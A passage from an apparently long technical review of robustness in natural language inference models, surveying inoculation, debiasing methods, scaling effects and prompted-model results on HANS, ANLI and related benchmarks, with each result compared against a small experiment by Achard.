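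The retrained encoder had learned to ignore one particular phrase. When Naik and colleagues changed the added phrase to "green is not red", it got only 49.0% right. By the standards of inoculation, its improvement on the original phrase would count as evidence that the new examples had filled a gap in the data. A more complex encoder gained less, reaching 49.3% on the phrase it had trained on, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 74.2% to 66.6%.

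Nie and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they retrained ESIM on their examples with either swapped subjects and objects or moved adjectives. They added 20,000 of these examples in every epoch.

| ESIM's training data | Correct on swapped subjects and objects | Correct on moved adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| SNLI and swaps | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| SNLI and moved adjectives | 1.0% | 99.6% |

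Training ESIM on one test partly taught it to give that test's label. The swaps in its training data were contradictions, and after training on them it called 26.9% of the adjective pairs contradictions, up from 9.6%. After training on the adjective pairs, which were neutral, it called 25.9% of the swaps neutral, up from 1.5%. Both tests require a model to keep track of which words belong together, so training on one should have helped on the other if ESIM had learned to do this in general.

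Achard's training and test examples have the same writer and the same three kinds of edit, so his 75% doesn't measure this sort of transfer. He could have measured it with his existing data by training on the negations and wishes and testing on the prepositions.

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) argue in *Diversify Your Datasets* that a model may succeed after inoculation because it has fitted the particular adversarial dataset, perhaps through a superficial clue, and might fail on another dataset about the same problem. They therefore modify inoculation so that the training and test examples differ in one controlled respect at a time.

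They fine-tuned a BERT model, already trained on MultiNLI, on two kinds of inference. In one, the hypothesis reorders a phrase from the premise, so that allies who "have promised to lend Italy some of their land" have promised "to lend some of their land to Italy". The other concerns numbers. For example, if a marriage lasted more than 7 years, it lasted more than 2 and didn't last less than 5.

Rozen and colleagues had crowd workers fill in sentence templates, which produced hundreds of examples with the same grammar but different words. They could then train BERT on short, simple sentences and test it on long, complex ones, or train it on one range of numbers and test it on another. BERT had trouble applying the lending pattern to more complex sentences unless its training examples included a fairly wide variety of them. It clearly failed to generalise to other ranges of numbers. Ordinary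 inoculation would probably have missed this, because its training and test examples come from the same range.

### Training pairs with similar wording and different labels

Training can do more when similar-looking pairs have different labels. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* describes an experiment close to the control that Achard's lacked. A program rewrote SNLI hypotheses in the passive without changing their labels, so "A woman is using a large umbrella" became "A large umbrella is being used by a woman". Where the label was entailment, the program also made a reversed version, "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", and labelled it a contradiction. The two passive sentences contain the same words, so a model can't tell them apart by word overlap.

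| Model | Passives, before retraining | Passives, after | Reversed passives, before | Reversed passives, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 83.0% | 73.3% | 1.1% | 50.4% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 86.7% | 1.4% | 98.3% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 84.3% | 89.2% | 5.4% | 99.2% |

ESIM and the language model learned to separate the two versions, and their accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs hardly changed. Decomposable Attention got only half of the reversals right and became less accurate on the correct passives, a decline that is unavoidable if the model can't use word order. In this case, inoculation distinguishes a gap in the training data from a limit in the model.

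Models may also score highly on reversals because the reversed sentences are absurd. A hypothesis-only classifier, which never sees the premise, got 96% of them right, since a caption about an umbrella using a woman is implausible whatever the premise. The experiment therefore also included claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, with people's names reversed. For example, "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" becomes "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name". Both versions are plausible, and a hypothesis-only classifier got only 16% of these reversals right.

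Retraining raised ESIM's accuracy on these reversals from 2.9% to 62.3%, and the language model's from 0% to 75.4%. With only 69 test examples, the 95% interval for ESIM runs from about 51% to 74%. Still, this is better evidence of a real repair than Achard's 13 points. The training data kept the original claims, which used the same names and were labeled entailment, so a model couldn't succeed by answering "contradiction" whenever the words matched. The training and test sentences came from the same program, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would handle other reversals.

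People can also write such contrasts by hand. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked annotators to make small changes to SNLI pairs so that the label changed. *PairCFR* (2024) reports 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 edited ones. Each original has four edited versions because, for each of the two other labels, annotators made one version by changing the premise and another by changing the hypothesis. Researchers call this counterfactually augmented data. Unlike Achard's training set, it has closely worded examples of all three labels.

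Training on counterfactually augmented data doesn't seem to make models better in general. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared models trained on this data with models trained on a similar amount of ordinary SNLI data. The counterfactual data gave no advantage on other data and could even make models less robust to adversarial examples. Huang et al. add that an earlier study of reading comprehension also found little benefit after accounting for the data's size and cost.

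One possible reason is a lack of variety. The 8,330 training pairs consist of only 1,666 originals and their edited versions, and the same number of ordinary pairs would cover more scenes and words. The kind of edit also matters, according to work by Joshi and He cited in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026). So although adding matched labels to Achard's data would make his test of repair fairer, it might not produce a larger repair.

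### Training that penalises the shortcut

Some methods change how a model learns and need no new labelled examples. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, penalise a model for answers that are inconsistent with each other. If one sentence contradicts another, for example, the second should also contradict the first. For sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$, the penalty for breaking this rule is

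$$\max\bigl(0,\;p(\text{contradiction}\mid s_1,s_2)-p(\text{contradiction}\mid s_2,s_1)\bigr)$$

If the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 for a pair of sentences and 0.3 for the same pair in reverse order, the penalty is 0.6. A search program edits sentences to find cases with a large penalty, while a language model filters out implausible ones. Training then reduces the penalty along with the usual errors. The generated sentences don't need correct labels.

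Minervini and Riedel report that this raised accuracy on their adversarial sets by up to 79.6% in relative terms (40% would become about 72%), but didn't always help on SNLI or MultiNLI. Besides the symmetry of contradiction, their rules require that every sentence entails itself, that entailment carries over from one step to the next, and that a pair can't be an entailment or neutral in one direction and a contradiction in the other. A model can follow all of these rules and still ignore word order, for example by predicting that "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" entail each other. Training for consistency is therefore useful, but it wouldn't correct the errors on swapped subjects and objects.

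In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava compared several methods that target shortcuts directly. They had a language model propose surface patterns in MultiNLI, such as "more than half of the words match", and kept those that predict a label. To check whether BERT relied on a pattern, they had a language model reword pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Removing word overlap lowered the probability BERT assigned to entailment by 11 to 15 points on average. The rewording may have changed other things, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of overlap.

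The most successful methods were versions of product of experts. A small classifier sees only the shortcut patterns, and during training its probabilities are multiplied by those of the main model:

$$p(\text{label})\propto p_{\text{main}}(\text{label})\times p_{\text{shortcut}}(\text{label})$$

Suppose the small classifier gives entailment a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. If entailment is correct, the product already gives it 0.8 when the main model rates all three labels equally, so the main model learns little from the pair. If contradiction is correct, the main model has to rate it eight times as likely as entailment just to make the two labels equally likely in the product. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs where the shortcut fails. At test time, it makes predictions without the small classifier. A weighted version also gives more influence to rare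 combinations of a pattern and a label.

The next table gives accuracy on the HANS examples where each shortcut fails, averaged over three training runs. Random guessing would score 50% in every column.

| Model and training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 52.4% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on balanced groups | 27.2% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 56.8% |
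| BERT, extra weight on earlier errors | 34.2% | 25.5% | 34.0% | 58.2% |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3% | 15.3% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| BERT, weighted product of experts | 55.5% | 19.3% | 34.7% | 65.0% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, weighted product of experts | 90.2% | 39.8% | 55.2% | 78.6% |

None of these models trained on HANS sentences, so they can't have learned its templates. That makes BERT's gain of 12.6 points better evidence of a general improvement than a gain from inoculation would be. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. But some of the patterns the method targets are measures of word overlap, and HANS tests for reliance on word overlap. On ANLI, which people wrote to fool particular models, BERT with product of experts scored 23%, 28% and 30% on the three rounds, below the 33% expected from guessing.

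The gain is also uneven. After the best treatment, BERT still does much worse than guessing on the subsequence and constituent examples. Its lexical overlap score varied widely between runs, as scores did among the 100 copies of BERT, with a standard deviation of almost 19 points. Part of the gain may also come from the model answering "non-entailment" more often. Ravuru and Srivastava say that entailment accuracy on HANS stayed above 97% for all but one method. But half of HANS consists of entailments, so the best treatment's overall score of 65.0% and its other scores imply an entailment accuracy of only about 93%, compared with 99% for ordinary BERT by the same calculation.

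Reducing a model's reliance on known patterns doesn't guarantee better inference either, because a model can stop using a shortcut without learning what to use instead. Fine-tuning on balanced groups, in which each pattern occurs equally often with every label, cut the effect of removing the patterns by 62%, compared with 52% for product of experts. But it raised BERT's HANS score by only 4.4 points, compared with 11.4 for product of experts. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa helped more than any of these treatments. With ordinary training, RoBERTa scored 74.5%, well above BERT's best score.

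## Whether stronger models still fail

RoBERTa with ordinary training did better on HANS than BERT did after the best repair, so stronger models may need less repair. Pretraining and size have almost eliminated some kinds of error but have reduced others much more slowly.

Chien and Kalita ran the same models on HANS and on the one-word substitutions by Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg. They fine-tuned every model on MultiNLI, but took ESIM's score on the substitutions from the original study, which trained ESIM on SNLI. MT-DNN is a BERT model with extra training on nine language tasks. The HANS columns cover only the examples where the shortcut fails.

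| Model | MultiNLI | One-word substitutions | HANS: lexical overlap | HANS: subsequence | HANS: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 76.8% | 65.6% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| BERT-base | 84.2% | 92.2% | 54.7% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| BERT-large | 85.8% | 94.2% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 44.7% |
| MT-DNN-base | 84.2% | 92.9% | 73.0% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| MT-DNN-large | 86.7% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 31.2% | 22.9% |

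BERT-large has 24 layers and BERT-base has 12. The extra layers added only 2 points on the substitutions, but 29 on lexical overlap.

### Knowledge of single words

Both sizes of BERT come close to the 94.1% accuracy that Glockner and colleagues estimated for people, so the substitutions are nearly solved. Some of the gain over ESIM comes from training data rather than pretraining, because ESIM reached 74.9% when its training data included MultiNLI.

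*Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared models more fairly by training them all on SNLI alone. BERT got 98% of the entailments and 93% of the contradictions right. ESIM got 99% of the entailments right but only 47% of the contradictions. KIM, the version of ESIM that uses WordNet, got 79% of the contradictions right, and GPT, an early pretrained language model from OpenAI, got 73%.

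The kind of error also changed. The precision and recall that Li and colleagues report imply that ESIM labeled roughly 3,300 of the 7,164 contradictions as entailments. GPT did so at most about 300 times, and BERT about 240 times. Most of GPT's errors on contradictions were "neutral" answers. So pretraining removed most of the false entailments, the errors that word matching would produce.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers reflected which of two words is more general. They found 32 pairs in the set where the premise entails the hypothesis but not the reverse, and swapped the two sentences. After the swap, the share of pairs labeled "entailment" fell by 97 percentage points for BERT but only 25 for ESIM, which tends to give the same answer after such a swap. When the two sentences meant the same thing, swapping them hardly changed BERT's answers. The test is small,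 but the difference between the two models is large.

BERT still made some errors that matter for Achard's examples. In one, the premise puts two people inside a cafe and two men outside, and the hypothesis puts the two people outside as well. KIM got this right, probably because WordNet lists "inside" and "outside" as opposites. *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2019) reports that BERT reached human-level accuracy on the set when also given a source of word knowledge.

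The set can't measure much further progress, partly because some of its labels are inconsistent. For example, in a sentence about a woman selling tomatoes among other things, replacing "tomatoes" with "carrots" is labeled neutral, but replacing it with "pumpkins" is labeled a contradiction. There don't seem to be published scores on the set for later models.

### Word order and longer training

The HANS scores in the table are harder to interpret because BERT's score on lexical overlap varies so much between training runs. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, dealt with this by fine-tuning each model six times on MultiNLI and reporting the median. They tested the models on the lexical overlap part of HANS after one pass through the training data and again after six. The last column below averages the two HANS columns,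 and random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Passes | MultiNLI | HANS, shortcut works | HANS, shortcut fails | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 53% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 55% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87% |
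| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 91% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96% |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by subtracting a model's score on examples where the shortcut fails from its score on examples where it works. With longer training, BERT-base's gap fell from 94 points to 18.5, but its average score rose only from 50% to 53%. The gap shrank mostly because the model answered "entailment" less often, and it still could barely tell the two kinds of example apart. The RoBERTa models did learn to tell them apart, since they kept nearly all their correct entailments.

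RoBERTa-large has nearly solved this part of HANS, yet its MultiNLI score is only 5.5 points above that of the weakest model in the table. Bandel and colleagues didn't test the subsequence and constituent parts, where even BERT-large gets less than half of the misleading examples right.

BERT-large improved on BERT-base much more on some of Chien and Kalita's templates than on others. For premises such as "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the secretary", which don't entail what follows "that", BERT-base got 30% right and BERT-large 90%. This suggests that a larger network can learn that a sentence may mention an event without presenting it as a fact, as in Achard's lunch pair. On passives, the score rose only from 4% to 30%. Both models got almost nothing right when "or" joined two clauses, as in "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author".

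Size seems to help only above a certain point. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) found that the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a similar encoder) did consistently better on HANS than the base versions, but going from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium didn't help. Achard tested ELECTRA-small, which is smaller than BERT-medium and so may be below the size at which larger models start to do better.

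### Why word order took longer

Models get much more practice with word meanings than with misleading word order. During pretraining, a model fills in hidden words, so it has to learn which words fit which contexts. Fine-tuning then adds many pairs whose label depends on how two words are related. But the lexical overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer on fewer than one in a thousand of MultiNLI's training pairs.

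Pretraining may well teach grammar too. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen think that BERT has the grammatical knowledge it needs but that fine-tuning rarely requires the model to use it, and Chien and Kalita agree.

Larger models may be better at learning from the few exceptions to a shortcut. Bandel and colleagues looked for signs of this in pretrained models before fine-tuning. They sorted 3,000 new sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts words better. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa had 4% and 8% lower perplexity than the base versions on probable sentences, and 15% and 33% lower on improbable ones. This evidence is indirect, because an improbable sentence isn't the same as a sentence pair that breaks a shortcut.

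The mix of training examples also matters. According to *Generalization in NLI*, RoBERTa-large did well on both MultiNLI and HANS after training on only the hardest quarter or so of MultiNLI. With biased examples amounting to another 13% of the data added, it could no longer handle HANS. The larger network could learn the distinction, but it could still pick up the shortcut from biased examples.

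### MERGE: the same problem with different words

A model can get most examples right and still be inconsistent, for instance by solving a problem about a girl but not the same problem about a boy. In MERGE, Zgreabăn and colleagues test for this with 2,222 SNLI problems and at least 20 variants of each, made by replacing a word that the premise and hypothesis share.

Zgreabăn and colleagues score the variants in two ways. Ordinary accuracy is the share of all variants a model gets right. The stricter score is the share of problems on which the model gets at least 90% of the variants right. Suppose there are three problems with 20 variants each, and a model gets 20, 20 and 14 right. Its ordinary accuracy is 54/60, or 90%, but its strict score is 67%, because it falls short of the required 18 on the third problem. If it had got 18 right on each problem, its ordinary accuracy would still be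 90%, but its strict score would be 100%.

The table gives results for seven of the 13 models, all of them fine-tuned on SNLI or on SNLI and other NLI data.

| Model | Original problems | All variants | At least 90% of variants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 89.6% | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 90.1% | 89.2% | 85.6% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.9% | 91.0% | 87.0% |
| ELECTRA-large | 90.6% | 90.0% | 84.1% |
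| ALBERT-xxlarge | 92.2% | 91.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-2-large | 90.9% | 89.5% | 83.2% |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.5% | 89.1% | 81.9% |

No model lost more than 1.4 points in ordinary accuracy, and BERT-large gained slightly. The strict scores are 4.3 to 8.6 points below accuracy on the original problems. GPT-2 and OPT, the two models that predict text from left to right, fell the most. Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that models generalise poorly even to these minimal changes. Their abstract gives a fall of 4% to 20%, but the larger figures come from requiring a model to get more than 90% of the variants right.

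That conclusion seems too harsh. If a model had an 89% chance of getting each variant right, independently of the others, it would get at least 18 out of 20 right on only 62% of the problems. The real models did so on 82% to 87%, so their errors are concentrated on particular problems. Zgreabăn and colleagues also report that models passed the strict test on about 93% of the problems whose original version they got right, and on almost none of the others.

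Some of the hardest problems are mislabeled in SNLI. For 31 problems, no model got any variant right, and only 29% of those problems had a correct label. There is also some evidence that the training data have gaps. When a model trained only on SNLI failed on the original problem but got a variant right, the new word was usually far more common in SNLI's training data than the word it replaced.

MERGE keeps the word overlap constant, so it measures sensitivity to particular words, a different weakness from the one Achard looked for. Zgreabăn and colleagues leave prompted models to future work.

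### Prompted models on HANS

A prompted model hasn't necessarily learned MultiNLI's shortcuts, because it may never have been trained to label MultiNLI pairs. But HANS was still hard for early large language models. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters largely avoided the shortcuts when its prompt included worked examples, and that its size and the length of its pretraining mattered.

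In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models with several kinds of prompt. The table shows how often some of the models were right on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. "Step by step" means the prompt asked the model to write out an analysis before it answered.

| Model | Prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
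|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Question only | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | Step by step | 100.0% | 61.3% | 94.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | Question only | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Question only | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | Question only | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | Three MultiNLI examples | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

On lexical overlap, the part of HANS that tests word order most directly, GPT-4 made no errors on the non-entailment examples and got 97% of the entailments right. It did worse on the other two parts, much as BERT-large had. Gemini-Pro also made errors. Its written analysis wrongly treated "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" as a restatement of "The professor recommended the bankers."

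Llama 2's last row shows how much a prompt can matter. With three examples from MultiNLI in the prompt, the model answered "entailment" almost every time. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, both with prompts of this kind and with the question alone. GPT-4's results don't fit that conclusion. Neither do Llama 2's results without examples, where the 70-billion-parameter model did much better than the 13-billion version on the subsequence and constituent parts.

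These models also made more errors when Yuan and colleagues added a true but irrelevant statement with a negation, such as "and green is not red", to each hypothesis. GPT-4's accuracy on MultiNLI pairs fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. With three worked examples that included an analysis, it scored 67.3%. So in 2024 a large prompted model still had some of the weakness that Bhullar found in ELECTRA-small. All of these models are now old, and nobody seems to have published HANS scores for models from 2025 and 2026.

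### Adversarial NLI

More recent results use Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose annotators tried over three rounds to write hypotheses that a strong model would get wrong. Its premises are passages of text, many from Wikipedia, which contain more names, dates and other details than SNLI's captions. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) breaks sentences into simple statements and links them in a graph, which lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI and 14 on ANLI.

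*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight language models on ANLI and MultiNLI without training them on either. For comparison, the table also includes two fine-tuned RoBERTa models. The MultiNLI score comes from RoBERTa-base, and the ANLI score comes from a RoBERTa-large model trained on several NLI datasets, including ANLI. Guessing would score 33%.

| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds |
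|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 56.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% |

The two OLMo models differ by half a point on MultiNLI but by 10 points on ANLI, so the ordinary test again does not show a difference between models that the harder one does. Grok 4.7, the only model here that reasons before it answers, has the highest score on ANLI but scores well below even BERT-base on MultiNLI. A likely reason is that MultiNLI scores depend partly on matching how the annotators used the labels, which a fine-tuned model learns from the training pairs and a prompted model has to guess.

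Modern models have clearly improved on ANLI. Qwen3.8-27B beats the fine-tuned RoBERTa by 19 points. All the modern models except Grok still miss at least a quarter of the examples, and Grok was tested on only the first 400 items of each task. The strongest models of late 2026 aren't in the table and may do better. Some of the remaining errors may come from doubtful labels, because ANLI favors examples that a model got wrong.

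### Removing the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis mainly wanted to know how much of a benchmark a model can solve without the words that people need. They removed all the nouns from the test pairs, among other changes, and measured the share of above-chance performance that each model kept:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on the intact text, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the score on the altered text, and $c$ is the score from guessing. RoBERTa-base scored 87.8% on intact MultiNLI pairs and 72.8% without nouns. With $c$ = 33.3, it kept (72.8 − 33.3)/(87.8 − 33.3), or 72%, of its margin over guessing.

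Removing nouns also pushes language models towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs without nouns, compared with 52% of the intact ones. Where they could, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score across all the pairs before choosing the label with the highest score. This raised DeepSeek's share from 22% to 49%. A similar correction would improve Achard's test, because every example in it has the same label.

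The systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok was the exception, with 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. Some of what the systems kept is legitimate. Without nouns, the original restaurant pair becomes "A is working outside of a" and "A is working in a", and a reader could still guess that these contradict each other. But the large difference between the datasets suggests that MultiNLI contains clues that ANLI mostly lacks.

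Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched public pretraining data for the text of MultiNLI premises to check whether the models might instead have memorized the dataset during pretraining. The models did about equally well on altered pairs whether or not the premise appeared in that data.

New examples provide a stronger test. The researchers took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and two language models that weren't part of the study wrote the hypotheses. The models followed MultiNLI's instructions for half the hypotheses and, for the rest, instructions that ruled out known clues to the label, such as a negation in a contradiction. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label and reported no problem. This left 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style and 148 without the known clues.

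| New pairs | Intact text | Share kept without nouns | Share kept with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI's style | 98–100% | 50–75% | 42–59% |
| Without known clues | 93–98% | 37–57% | 62–74% |

After the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the other pairs. When the researchers left only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", all seven models they tested kept less of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the others. No model could have memorised these pairs, so the models seem to use such clues when they are available.

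But the models don't depend on these clues. On the 148 pairs without known clues, they scored 93% to 98% on intact text, so they can usually draw the right inference from the sentences themselves. Because there are so few pairs, the 95% interval for the lowest score is wide, about 88% to 96%.

These pairs are probably easier than most. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis warn that most of them have only one volunteer's label, that none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and that the hypotheses without clues are also longer. They used one prompt for each task and could check the pretraining data of only some models. They removed only known clues in the hypothesis, so a model could still use word overlap between the two sentences. High scores on these pairs therefore don't show that the models would recognise contradictions as closely worded as Achard's.

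### A more sceptical assessment

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that language models do well on NLI examples like those they trained on, but that their performance declines quickly on other kinds. He concludes that they rely more on pattern recognition than on deeper reasoning.

His evidence on NLI comes from older models. Two of the studies he cites tested BERT. A third, from 2024, used pairs of sentences from computer science papers. On those pairs, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model had an F1 score of 77 and Llama 2, the better of two prompted models, had 52, compared with 89 for experts and 80 for non-experts. RoBERTa's score fell by only about 2 points when the test came from a different area of computer science, which is not a quick decline.

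Lappin also interprets similar experiments differently from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who co-wrote the noun-removal study. He cites a 2021 study, led by Talman, in which BERT did surprisingly well after researchers removed important words. Lappin takes this as a sign that BERT relies on surface patterns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis now argue that such results reveal more about the benchmark than the model, because researchers can't use a benchmark that rewards clues to tell whether a model needs them. Results on the new pairs without clues support their interpretation for current models, but only on fairly easy sentences.

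More recent evidence for Lappin's view comes from outside NLI. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on reworded versions of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, while changing the grammar lowered it by 1.6. Larger models weren't reliably more robust.

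Part of this fall may be due to poor synonyms. In one question about Abraham Maslow, "Ladder of necessities" replaces the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", which is his own term. Even a student who knew the subject might hesitate. In NLI, by contrast, BERT-large did far better on one-word substitutions than on most of the misleading grammar in HANS. These results are hard to compare, though, because HANS tests whether a model detects that grammar has changed the meaning, while Kostić and colleagues tried to keep the meaning the same.

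### Current models and Achard's 100 examples

None of these studies used the 100 contradictions Achard wrote, and it isn't clear whether anyone has run a current model on them. His 62% comes from one small fine-tuned classifier. A large prompted model differs from it in size, pretraining and how it learns what the labels mean, so it could make different kinds of errors.

A current model would probably get the skateboarder pair right, since even the fairly small Qwen3-8B handled simple negated premises almost perfectly. The restaurant pair is less certain, because even a model that can infer that a worker on the roof isn't inside might answer "neutral" if it hasn't been given the rule that both sentences describe the same event. The prompt would have to include that rule for a fair comparison with ELECTRA-small.

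Fine-tuning ELECTRA-large with Achard's code would be a useful first step. The model has the same general design and pretraining task as his classifier, and it would learn the same-event rule from the same SNLI pairs. If it scored far above 62% on contradictions like his and also did well on matching entailments, the weakness he found would mainly affect small networks.
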